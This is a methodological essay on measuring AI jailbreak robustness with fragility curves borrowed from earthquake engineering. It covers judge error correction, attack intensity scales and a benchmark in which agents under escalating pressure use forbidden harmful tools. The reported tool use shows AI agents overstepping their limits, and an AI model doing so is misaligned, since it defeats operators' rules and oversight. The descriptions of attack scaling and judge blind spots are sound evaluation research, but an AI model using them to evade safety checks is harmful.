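ASRs measured under different conditions can be impossible to compare. One published study reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. The new attack had 392 responses to each request in which it could succeed, while the established one had a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

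The goals can also be wrong. The same paper examines 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues published in 2024, in 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. Many requests only asked whether the model could do something. Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs of 31% to 52% for the whole set with no attack, depending on the model.

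Harmless requests of this kind raise the left-hand end of a fragility curve. The model rightly answers them at zero intensity, so the curve makes it seem to fail often without any pressure. Testers can avoid this by checking each request against the success criteria before the test and dropping any that a model may properly answer.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with a clear definition of failure, a judge will apply it imperfectly. Two numbers describe its mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that a tester should expect on average, with one response per request:

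E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term is the real failures that the judge catches. The second term is its false alarms among the remaining responses, which are a share 1 − α of the total.

In their example, two systems each fail on half of the requests, so α is 0.5 for both. The judge is right about 80% of responses from either system, but it makes different mistakes. Those figures imply the following rates:

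| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

A tester who knows both error rates can undo their effect. Collecting the terms in α gives E(ASR) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α, and replacing the expected ASR with the measured one gives

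α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from human-labelled responses and adds a confidence interval.

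The correction assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning that the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every sampling error, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. A measured ASR below the FPR gives a negative α, and one above the TPR gives an α greater than one. Either result means that the error rates are wrong for these responses or that the sample is too small.

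*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported ASR of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some responses. A judge that misses every failure would report zero too. If the judge is known from labelled responses to catch 20% of failures, and it flags none of 1,000 independent responses, the rate of flagged responses is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the true rate is at most five times that, or about 1.5%.

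Reusing one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a counterexample in which two kinds of judge often mistook one safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### How reliable automated judges are

Judges in recent tests have made very different mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a group of judges tuned to miss few harmful responses, which also means more false alarms. The last column below shows the corrected value for a reported ASR of 50%.

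| Source | Harmful responses missed | Acceptable responses flagged | True rate if the judge reports 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 23.6% | 2.3% | 64% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 16.4% | 37.9% | 26% |
| *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* | 7% (1 of 15) | 0% (0 of 85) | 54% |

The same reported score can therefore correspond to a true rate of 26% or 64%. The last row is based on one annotator and 100 responses, so its error rates are rough. With the MLCommons judges, any reported rate below 37.9% would give a negative estimate. MLCommons warns against treating its benchmark's absolute rates as precise and compares each system with a fixed reference so that shared errors partly cancel.

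Missed failures also affect the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak. With a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%, a reported success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%. If those error rates held everywhere, nearly every request would have to succeed before a jailbreak counted as universal, and the published totals would be too low. But the error rates varied by subject and by model, so the threshold was stricter for some than for others.

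The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes hard cases, and accuracy over all responses would be higher. Because of this selection, the labels also can't be used to estimate a TPR or an FPR. They do give the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, and the study multiplies each ASR by this share to correct it. For single responses, this removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the failures that the judge missed.

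Using several judges helps less than expected because they can make the same mistakes. In the same study, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too.

### False alarms over repeated attempts

A judge's error rate that matters little for a single attempt can account for most of the recorded failures when a test allows many attempts. Suppose a model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability f, independently of the others. The probability that the judge flags at least one of N responses to a request is then 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

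| Attempts per request | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 21% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 90% |

If the judge wrongly marks 1% of acceptable responses as failures, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. These false positives form a plausible fragility curve with a median capacity of 69 attempts. To keep them below 5% of requests at 100 attempts, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 acceptable responses.

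Missed failures become less important as attempts increase. A judge that misses 23.6% of harmful responses will miss both of two harmful responses only about 6% of the time, if its errors are independent. So a judge that understates the ASR after one attempt can overstate it after 100. The correction formula above doesn't work for ASR@N with the error rates for single responses, because what matters then is how often the judge is wrong about a whole request. (Modelling ASR@N itself is a separate problem.)

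Real errors are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) observes that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too. Different answers to one request often resemble each other, so false alarms probably cluster on certain requests. If the judge had a 10% false positive rate on a tenth of the requests and never erred on the rest, its average would still be 1%, but only about 10% of requests would appear broken after 100 attempts. So the 63% figure is the high end for an average error rate of 1%.

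Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect when they sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B. After one response to each request, all three of their judging methods gave an ASR of 0%. After 100 responses to each, keyword matching gave 100%, a trained classifier 80% and the language-model judge 50%. One author's informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. Repetition did draw harmful answers from a model that had refused every request the first time, but keyword matching gave more than twice the rate found by the informal reading, partly because it counted incoherent text as success.

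False alarms can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the correction for precision. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Under a stricter rule, a person would check each flagged response and let the attack continue if it was a false alarm. This would remove nearly all the false alarms and require human review only of flagged responses.

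### Judge errors that bend the curve

If the judge's error rates are the same at every intensity, they compress the curve. The reported failure rate starts at the FPR instead of zero and levels off at the TPR instead of one, so the fitted curve needs a lower and an upper plateau. The apparent median capacity also shifts. With the MLCommons error rates, the reported rate reaches 50% at the intensity where the true rate is 26%.

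Error rates that change with intensity are a bigger problem because they alter the shape of the curve. Stronger attacks often produce stranger text, which is harder to judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese-language responses to plain and altered requests. In 45 of 49 combinations of judge and subject, the judges disagreed with the reference labels more often when the requests were altered. They failed most often on two alterations based on acrostics, which also produced the highest rates of unsafe responses. The judges caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe responses on one, and between 1.33% and 26.43% on the other. Language models helped to produce the reference labels, and experts checked only samples of them, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

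An invented example shows what this can do to a curve:

| Attack strength | True failure rate | TPR | FPR | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Strong | 80% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 42% |

Under strong attacks the model fails four times out of five, but the judge misses half of those failures. The reported rates therefore make it look as if the model resists strong attacks fairly well and extra effort gains an attacker little. A tester who measured the judge's errors only on weak attacks would correct the last reported rate to about 43% and miss the problem.

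To detect this, people have to label some responses in every stripe (the set of trials at one intensity), for each model and attack family. The sample should include responses that the judge did not flag, because any failures it missed are among them. Weak attacks produce few harmful responses, which makes the TPR hard to estimate, and very strong attacks may produce few acceptable ones, which makes the FPR hard to estimate. The formula for the expected ASR multiplies the TPR by α and the FPR by 1 − α, so the rate that is harder to estimate at each end also has less effect on the result there. Weak attacks still need many labels. With 400 acceptable responses and a false positive rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, which is too large if the model's true failure rate is also about 1%.

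## Choosing a scale of attack strength

The failure criterion and the judge determine the vertical axis of a fragility curve. For the horizontal axis, AI testers must choose among at least eight candidate intensity measures, from the number of attempts to the capability of the attacker. Earthquake engineers face a similar choice, because they can describe the same shaking by its peak acceleration, peak velocity, duration or total energy. They have developed criteria for choosing among these measures and ways to check whether a measure meets those criteria.

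### What engineers require of an intensity measure

Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, compared several measures of ground-motion intensity by two criteria. A measure is efficient if a structure responds similarly to all ground motions of equal intensity. It is sufficient if, once engineers know the intensity, other facts about the earthquake, such as its magnitude or distance, don't help them predict the response. They simulated how three buildings would respond to sets of earthquake recordings and used linear regression to quantify both properties. One of the measures was relatively efficient and sufficient for all three buildings. Lachanas (2023) adds that engineers must be able to estimate the hazard in terms of the measure.

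A more efficient measure of attack strength requires fewer trials. The standard error of ln θ is roughly proportional to β/√n, where β is the dispersion and n is the number of trials, so a measure with half the dispersion needs a quarter as many trials for the same precision.

A sufficient scale prevents a bias that more trials can't remove. Suppose long earthquakes do more damage than short ones with the same peak acceleration. An engineer who tests a building mostly with short recordings will draw a curve that is too low for a site where long earthquakes are common. The same kind of bias arises in AI testing if one attack family works better than another at equal intensity and testers use a different mix of families than attackers do.

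Grigoriu and Radu (2021), in *Are seismic fragility curves fragile?*, list scale robustness as a further requirement. Engineers have few recordings of very strong earthquakes, so they often scale up recordings of weaker ones. A measure is scale robust if this scaling doesn't bias the results. AI testers take a similar risk when they repeat a cheap attack thousands of times to represent a well-funded attacker, who might put the same resources into a better attack.

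### Grigoriu's criticism

The measures engineers use may not meet these criteria. Grigoriu (2016), in *A New Perspective on Seismic Intensity Measures*, writes that efficiency and sufficiency are "rarely if ever satisfied in practice". He mainly criticizes spectral acceleration, which is based on the response of a simple oscillator that always springs back. A real structure bends permanently in a strong earthquake and then sways differently. Grigoriu simulated 10,000 ground motions and compared their spectral acceleration with the peak displacement of a system that can bend permanently. The two were nearly independent among the largest values, so spectral acceleration was of little use for predicting the response to the earthquakes most likely to cause damage.

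Grigoriu and Radu found the same pattern at an invented site with three faults, where they knew the true hazard. The simple oscillator's response predicted that of the more complex system satisfactorily when they scaled the ground motions down to a tenth of their strength, but poorly at full strength and at ten times full strength. The choice of measure also affects the finished curve. Ciano, Gioffre and Grigoriu (2020), in *The role of intensity measures on the accuracy of seismic fragilities*, got very different curves for the same structure when they used different measures.

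These studies used simulated ground motions, and the first two used a very simple system in place of a building. Luco and Cornell reached a more favourable result partly because they tailored their measures to the structure. But Vargas-Alzate (2022) also found that most of the 18 measures tested were not sufficient. *Estimation of fragilities by the modified intensity measures (IMs)*, a 2021 follow-up to Grigoriu's work, accepts that the standard method is very useful, provided engineers have an efficient measure. The main lesson for AI testers is to check a scale under strong attacks, because a scale that predicts failure well under weak attacks may not do so under strong ones.

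### The candidates for AI

The table lists what each candidate leaves out and who could estimate how often each intensity occurs in real use.

| Intensity measure | What it leaves out | Who could estimate the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The quality and cost of each attempt | The provider, from its logs, if it can link an attacker's accounts |
| Calls to the target model | Work by the attacker's own models | The provider, with the same difficulty |
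| Compute | Effort spent before the test | Nobody, since attackers can compute on their own machines |
| Money or expert hours | The skill of the person spending them | Investigators of past misuse, roughly |
| Conversation turns | What the attacker writes in each turn | The provider, from its logs |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | How relevant the examples are | The provider, from its logs |
| Fine-tuning steps | The training data and the size of each step | The provider of a fine-tuning service, but nobody for downloaded models |
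| Attacker's capability | The attack method and the effort | Analysts, partly, from the models on the market |

#### Attempts and calls to the target

An attempt is one complete try at a harmful request, while a call is one response from the target model. A ten-turn conversation is therefore one attempt but ten calls.

He and colleagues recommend measuring attack strength in calls to the target model when comparing black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's parameters. Every such attack has to call the target, but only some use an attacking model or a judge of their own. Access to the target is also limited, because providers cap the rate of calls and may suspend accounts that send repeated harmful requests. Anyone running a test can count calls, even to a closed model. He and colleagues count every response, including refusals, blocked answers and responses that an attack uses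 only for exploration, so a request for ten answers at once counts as ten calls.

Their own results show that the number of calls is not enough to measure attack strength. They gave eight attacks up to 100 calls per request against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the attack success rate ranged from 29.5% to 99.0%. The average was 83%, but that figure depends on which attacks they included.

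The spread arises partly because some attacks do work that a count of target calls leaves out. The attack that reached 99.0% made only 2.5 target calls per request on average, because another model rewrote the request, sometimes several times, before each call. He and colleagues therefore record calls to the attacking model separately. Among the attacks that use such a model, none needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate they examined. They also acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out message length, the price of access and the time people spend writing templates.

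The number of attempts has the same weakness, because a tester who knows only that number can't tell how fast the ASR will grow. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the ASR grows slowly, as a polynomial, with the number of sampled answers when the attacker adds nothing to the request, but can grow exponentially when the attacker inserts adversarial text into the prompt.

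#### Compute

Computation puts attacks that work very differently on a common scale, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used it for that reason. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, did the same for four kinds of attack: optimization, repeated refinement of a prompt, sampling with selection, and genetic algorithms. They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. In its simplest form, with a score of zero at zero compute, this curve is

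S(x) = S_max (1 − e^(−x/c))

where x is the compute, S_max is the highest score the attack can reach, and c sets how quickly it gets there. The curve is steepest at the start and can level off well below complete success. A lognormal fragility curve starts flat and eventually reaches one. A tester who wanted to fit a fragility curve to such data would need to add a ceiling and check the shape at low compute.

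Wang and colleagues found that prompting-based attacks tend to use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones, and that misinformation is typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. The attack family and the subject of the request therefore help to predict success, so compute alone is not sufficient.

Compute also leaves out the effort spent preparing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero compute, however long it took to compile. The lognormal formula can't represent such an attack correctly. It takes the logarithm of the intensity, so the predicted probability of failure must approach zero as compute does.

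For closed models, outsiders can only estimate the target's compute. He and colleagues also note that attacks using equal compute can differ greatly in how much they interact with the target. One attacker may use all of it on a private machine before making any calls to the target, while another uses it on a thousand calls that the provider can see.

#### Money and expert hours

Money can combine compute, access fees and wages in one figure that customers and regulators understand, but prices change. If every cost an attacker faced fell by half, the median capacity in dollars would also halve, even though the model was the same. The dispersion would not change, because halving every intensity shifts all the logarithms by the same amount. Testers can correct a curve for a general fall in prices by rescaling θ. They can't do this if compute prices fall while wages stay the same, because the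 change affects some attacks more than others.

The result also depends on who spends the money. In the FAR.AI tests, combinations chosen by an experienced tester produced universal jailbreaks much more often than random combinations did. An hour of expert work is not a standard unit either, unless the report describes the expert's experience and tools.

#### Turns, examples and fine-tuning

Conversation turns and harmful examples in the prompt are easy to count, and providers can find both in their logs. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* notes earlier work in which attack success followed power laws in the number of attempts and in the number of harmful examples. In a power law, doubling the count always multiplies the outcome by the same factor. This regularity suggests that such counts are useful scales within one kind of attack, but they can't be a common scale because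 many attacks use a single turn and no examples.

Neither the number of turns nor the number of examples is a sufficient measure of attack strength on its own. An attacker can spend ten turns repeating a refused request or working towards it, and the model may respond very differently. A model may also comply with the bare request, so a fragility curve over examples needs a lower plateau at the failure rate for zero examples.

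Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it is more like removing bolts from a building than shaking it harder. A tester can still plot the probability of failure against the number of training steps. But steps vary in how much data they use and how much they change the parameters, so the number of steps is meaningful only if the tester fixes the training data and settings.

#### The capability of the attacker

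*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, and over 600 in its current version. The S-shaped curve that relates the ASR to the capability gap becomes a straight line on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The study fits the line separately for each target. The median k is 1.73 and the median b is −0.79. With those values, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. The success rate is 7% at a gap of −1, where the attacker is less capable than the target, and 72% at a gap of +1.

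The lognormal form does not apply to the gap, because the gap can be negative and negative values have no logarithm. The S-shaped curve on the gap itself replaces it. With the median values, this curve reaches 50% at a gap of 0.46, and its standard deviation is π/(1.73√3), or about 1.05 units of the gap. That spread is not comparable with a dispersion on a logarithmic scale of calls, because the units differ.

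The capability gap is not sufficient either, because stronger attack methods shifted the curve and made it steeper. Some early Llama models also did not fit the general pattern. These exceptions matter less for a fragility curve, which describes one target at a time, but they rule out predicting a new model's curve from its capability alone.

#### The probability of harmful output at each budget

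Kapoor and colleagues keep the number of queries on the horizontal axis but change what the vertical axis shows. Bounded harm reachability is their name for the probability of a harmful answer that they estimated for each prompt. From it they define a curve over the attacker's budget:

GAS(q) = the largest harm reachability among the original prompt and the prompts tried within q queries

GAS stands for generative-attack susceptibility. The curve cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds prompts to choose from. Kapoor and colleagues calculate it separately for each attack method to avoid pooling methods that behave differently.

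GAS(q) is the largest failure probability among the prompts tried, not the probability of at least one failure within q queries. Suppose an attacker tries ten prompts, each with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. GAS is then 0.10. But if the attacker samples one answer to each prompt, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

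GAS is useful for showing whether an attacker is finding better prompts or only making more attempts. Calculating it requires the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for closed models. Developers can calculate it for their own models, but they would still need an ordinary fragility curve to show how often attacks succeed within each budget.

### Testing whether a scale is sufficient

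All these candidates omit something, so testers need to find out how much the omissions matter. They can do so by rewriting the lognormal fragility curve as a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(P) = a + b ln x

Here P is the probability of failure at intensity x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. The slope b is 1/β, and a is −ln θ/β. If the scale is sufficient, the same line fits every attack family. The test has four steps:

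1. Run every family at the same intensities and on the same requests, and check that the judge's error rates don't differ between families.
2. Fit one line to all the results.
3. Fit the results again with a separate a for each family, and then with a separate b as well.
4. Compare how well the lines fit. The usual statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed results.

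If a family has no effect, adding one parameter raises this statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A higher value is therefore evidence that the family still predicts failure among attacks of the same intensity.

He et al. published enough data for a simple version of the test. They ran two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 200 requests for both. One is a branching search guided by another model, and the other samples random variations. The last two columns show the median capacity and dispersion of the lognormal curves that pass through the published rates.

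| Attack | ASR, 5 calls | ASR, 100 calls | θ, in calls | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 60.5% | 91.5% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Random variation | 43.5% | 96.0% | 6.5 | 1.6 |

At five calls, fitting a separate rate for each attack instead of a common one gives a statistic of 11.6, far above 3.84. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, although both attacks faced the same requests. The ranking reverses by 100 calls. The two fitted curves cross at about 25 calls, so their slopes differ too, and an extra a for each family would not be enough. A lognormal curve always fits two points exactly, so these data can't be used to check whether the shape is right.

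Target calls are also an inefficient measure, because the dispersions are large. Raising the failure rate from 50% to 84% requires multiplying the intensity by e^β, which is about 15 for branching search and 5 for random variation. For the building in the earlier example, which has a dispersion of 0.4, the factor is only 1.5.

However, a tester can't choose a scale by the smallest β alone. Squaring every number of calls would double β without changing the information in the data. Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the scatter in the structure's response, such as its sideways movement, which has the same unit whatever the intensity measure. AI testers often can't do this because their tests record only whether the model failed.

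A fairer comparison tests how well each scale predicts outcomes. GEM Science Tools' *Intensity Measure Selection*, a guide to earthquake-risk software, ranks measures by their relative sufficiency in bits, the unit of information. AI testers could do something similar by fitting a curve on each candidate scale and using it to predict held-out trials. They would score each scale by averaging, over those trials, the base-2 logarithm of the probability its curve gave to the actual outcome. If one scale typically gave the outcome a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.6, the first would score higher by log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.4 bits per trial.

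Whether a scale passes the test depends partly on sample size. With 50 requests per family and failure rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two families is 10 percentage points, so a test could easily miss the 17-point gap in the table. With tens of thousands of trials, almost any scale would fail, because even tiny differences between families would be statistically significant. The size of the difference therefore matters more than the test result. If separating the families changes θ by 5%, one curve is usually enough, but a factor of 2.7, as in the table, is too large to ignore.

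Testers should repeat the procedure with other facts about the attack, such as the subject of the request and its language. Kazantzi and Vamvatsikos (2015), in *Intensity measure selection for vulnerability studies of building classes*, ran their significance tests at several levels of structural response, because a measure can be sufficient at one level but not at another. AI testers should likewise test low and high intensities separately, since a single test over the whole range could miss a family that has an advantage only under strong attacks.

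### Separate curves or a fragility surface

If attack family still predicts failure, the simplest solution is a separate curve for each family, because families are categories, with no meaningful halfway point between a template and a gradient search. If the missing factor is a quantity, such as the number of calls to the attacking model, a tester can put it on a second axis and report a fragility surface, which gives the probability of failure for each combination of the two measures.

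Segura, Padgett and Paultre (2020), in *Fragility Surfaces for Efficient Seismic Assessment of Gravity Dams via Surrogate Modeling*, built one for a 78-metre concrete dam in Canada. They used peak ground velocity and Arias intensity, which accounts for both the strength and the duration of shaking. They simulated the dam under 250 ground motions, fitted a fast approximation to the results, and used it to estimate the probability of failure at 10,000 combinations of the two measures. The fitted surface is the product of two bell-curve functions, one for each measure. For a slide of at least 25 millimetres, which they class as moderate damage, it is

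P = Φ((v − 10.2)/16.0) × Φ((I − 0.62)/0.64)

where v is velocity in centimetres per second and I is Arias intensity in metres per second. At a velocity of 20, the probability is 31% if the Arias intensity is 0.5 and 72% if it is 2.0. A curve over velocity alone would give one value for both earthquakes. For three of the four damage states, such a curve lay close to the results for high Arias intensity, and Segura and colleagues warn that it can overstate the risk. Gehl, Douglas and Seyedi found that surfaces for masonry buildings significantly reduced the uncertainty in predicted damage.

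AI testers should think carefully before copying the product form. At an Arias intensity of 0.5, the second factor is 0.42, so the probability can't exceed 42% at any velocity. For an attack, the same form would mean that no number of calls could make up for a weak attacking model. This may be true of an attack that soon runs out of fixed templates, but it is less plausible for one that can keep sampling new variations. A form that allows one kind of effort to replace the other is

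Φ⁻¹(P) = a + b ln x + c ln z

where x could be the number of target calls and z the number of attacker calls. Doubling z then has the same effect as multiplying x by 2^(c/b). If the second measure is the capability gap, which can be negative, the tester would use the gap itself instead of its logarithm.

Surfaces need many more trials than single curves. A grid of five intensities on each axis has 25 combinations, so 1,000 trials leave only 40 for each, with a standard error of 8 percentage points at a failure rate of 50%. Fitting a formula recovers some of the lost precision, as it does for a single curve. Segura and colleagues also caution that a surface over two related measures can include earthquakes that will almost never happen. An AI surface would also include unlikely combinations, such as an attacker with a very large budget who uses only the weakest available model, and testers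 can save trials by leaving these out.

### Ordered levels and true quantities

Some tests have no natural unit of intensity. A tester may be able to rank attacks from mild to severe and number them from 1 to 4, but the numbers give only the order, so level 4 does not mean twice as strong as level 2. Calls and dollars, by contrast, are quantities, so doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

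The lognormal formula depends on these ratios. Changing the unit of a true quantity rescales θ and leaves β the same, but renumbering a set of ordered levels can change both arbitrarily. Suppose a model fails on 7%, 31%, 69% and 93% of trials at four levels of increasing severity. The table shows lognormal curves fitted to these rates under three sets of labels, all in the same order.

| Labels for the four levels | θ | β |
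|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 32 | 2.3 |

The failures are identical in every row, yet the dispersion varies by a factor of almost five. The median capacity always lies between the second and third levels, but nothing else about it stays the same when the levels are relabelled. For ordered levels, testers should therefore report the failure rate at each level, with its uncertainty, and name the levels between which the rate passes 50%. They can still check whether one model fails less often than another at every level. But they shouldn't report that one model can withstand twice as much as another, or draw conclusions from the steepness of a line between the levels.

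A tester could turn the levels into a measured scale by running each attack on a fixed reference model and using the model's failure rate as the attack's intensity. Spectral acceleration works similarly, with a simple oscillator as the reference, so Grigoriu's criticism applies here too. Attacks that break a small reference model may not be the ones that break a much more capable system, particularly at high intensities. The reference model must also stay the same across reports, and developers must not train new models on the attacks that define the scale.

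## Grading workplace pressure and distribution shift

Language models also misbehave when nobody attacks them. An agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) may break a rule because a deadline is close or because the permitted method doesn't work. It may also fail because its working conditions differ from those in training. Testers can draw a fragility curve for such failures if they can grade the pressure or the change in conditions.

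### Twelve levels of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) built a scale of workplace pressure and tested twelve models on it. Its 5,874 tasks combine 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an agent copies itself or gathers resources without permission. The tools the models use only simulate dangerous actions.

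In each task, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions state that either would complete the task, but they forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault is in the system behind it. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool, and only the last counts as a failure.

Every kind of pressure has five components, each with intensity levels from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The tests use only levels 1 to 9. The table shows one component for each kind of pressure.

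| Kind of pressure | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline is more than six months away | Less than an hour remains |
| Financials | The risk of default is 1–5% | The risk is above 95% |
| Self-preservation | The agent has a 1–10% risk of replacement | The risk is 85–99% |
| Power-seeking | Success brings authority over less than 5% of the organization | Success brings authority over 99.9% |
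| Resource deprivation | 95–99% of computing capacity is left | Less than 1% is left |
| Evaluation awareness | A risky action has a 90–99% chance of detection | The chance is 0.01% |

The last name is confusing because these messages tell the agent that oversight has weakened, which has nothing to do with whether it realizes it is in a test.

Sehwag and colleagues combined the components into a series of twelve messages of increasing pressure. The senders also become more senior, from automated notifications to board members. The horizontal axis runs from 0 (no pressure messages) to 12. These numbers only show the order of the levels, so a median capacity or dispersion calculated from them would depend on how the levels are numbered.

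The next table gives the share of tasks on which each model had used the harmful tool by a given level. Sehwag and colleagues directly measured the figures that have a decimal point. The whole numbers are approximations, calculated by multiplying each model's final rate by the share of its failures that had occurred by that level. The last column gives the results when the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name.

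| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 | Level 12, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 18% | 25% | 31% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
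| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 28% | 46% | 52% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 50% | 61% | 65% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 49% | 60% | 65% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 63% | 68% | 73% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 31% | 71% | 77% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 58% | 77% | 78% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

All these models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the curves show differences that a single score would not. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly equal failure rates, at 3.6% and 3.7%. By the last message, Gemini 2.0 Flash has failed more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The two Gemini models at the bottom of the table end with almost the same failure rate, although one started with a rate ten times the other's. GPT-4o and o4-mini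 switch order after the first message.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered yes in fewer than 1% of scenarios on average, so asking them about the rules would not have revealed any of this.

### Pressure that rises within one episode

Engineers who simulate a building under several earthquakes normally start each run with the building undamaged. PropensityBench is more like shaking one building harder and harder without repairing it. The agent receives all twelve messages in one episode and keeps the whole conversation in its context. It has up to 12 turns at each of 13 levels, so an episode can last 156 turns. The episode ends as soon as the agent uses the harmful tool.

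The curves therefore describe the time to first failure. An agent that reaches level 12 has read eleven earlier messages and may have seen the safe tool fail dozens of times, so it may behave differently from an agent that receives message 12 at the start. The curves also can't decrease, because a failed task stays failed.

To see how the agents respond to each new message, let F(k) be the share of tasks that have failed by level k. The probability that a task fails at level k, given that it has survived until then, is

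h(k) = [F(k) − F(k−1)] / [1 − F(k−1)]

For GPT-4o, this probability is about 10% at the first message and 2% at each of the next two. From the fourth message on, it stays between 3% and 6%, with no upward trend. The curve climbs steadily to 46.1% mainly because the model keeps receiving messages, and later ones are hardly more effective than those in the middle. However, the tasks it fails most easily drop out first, so the messages may be getting more effective while the remaining tasks are ones it is less likely to fail.

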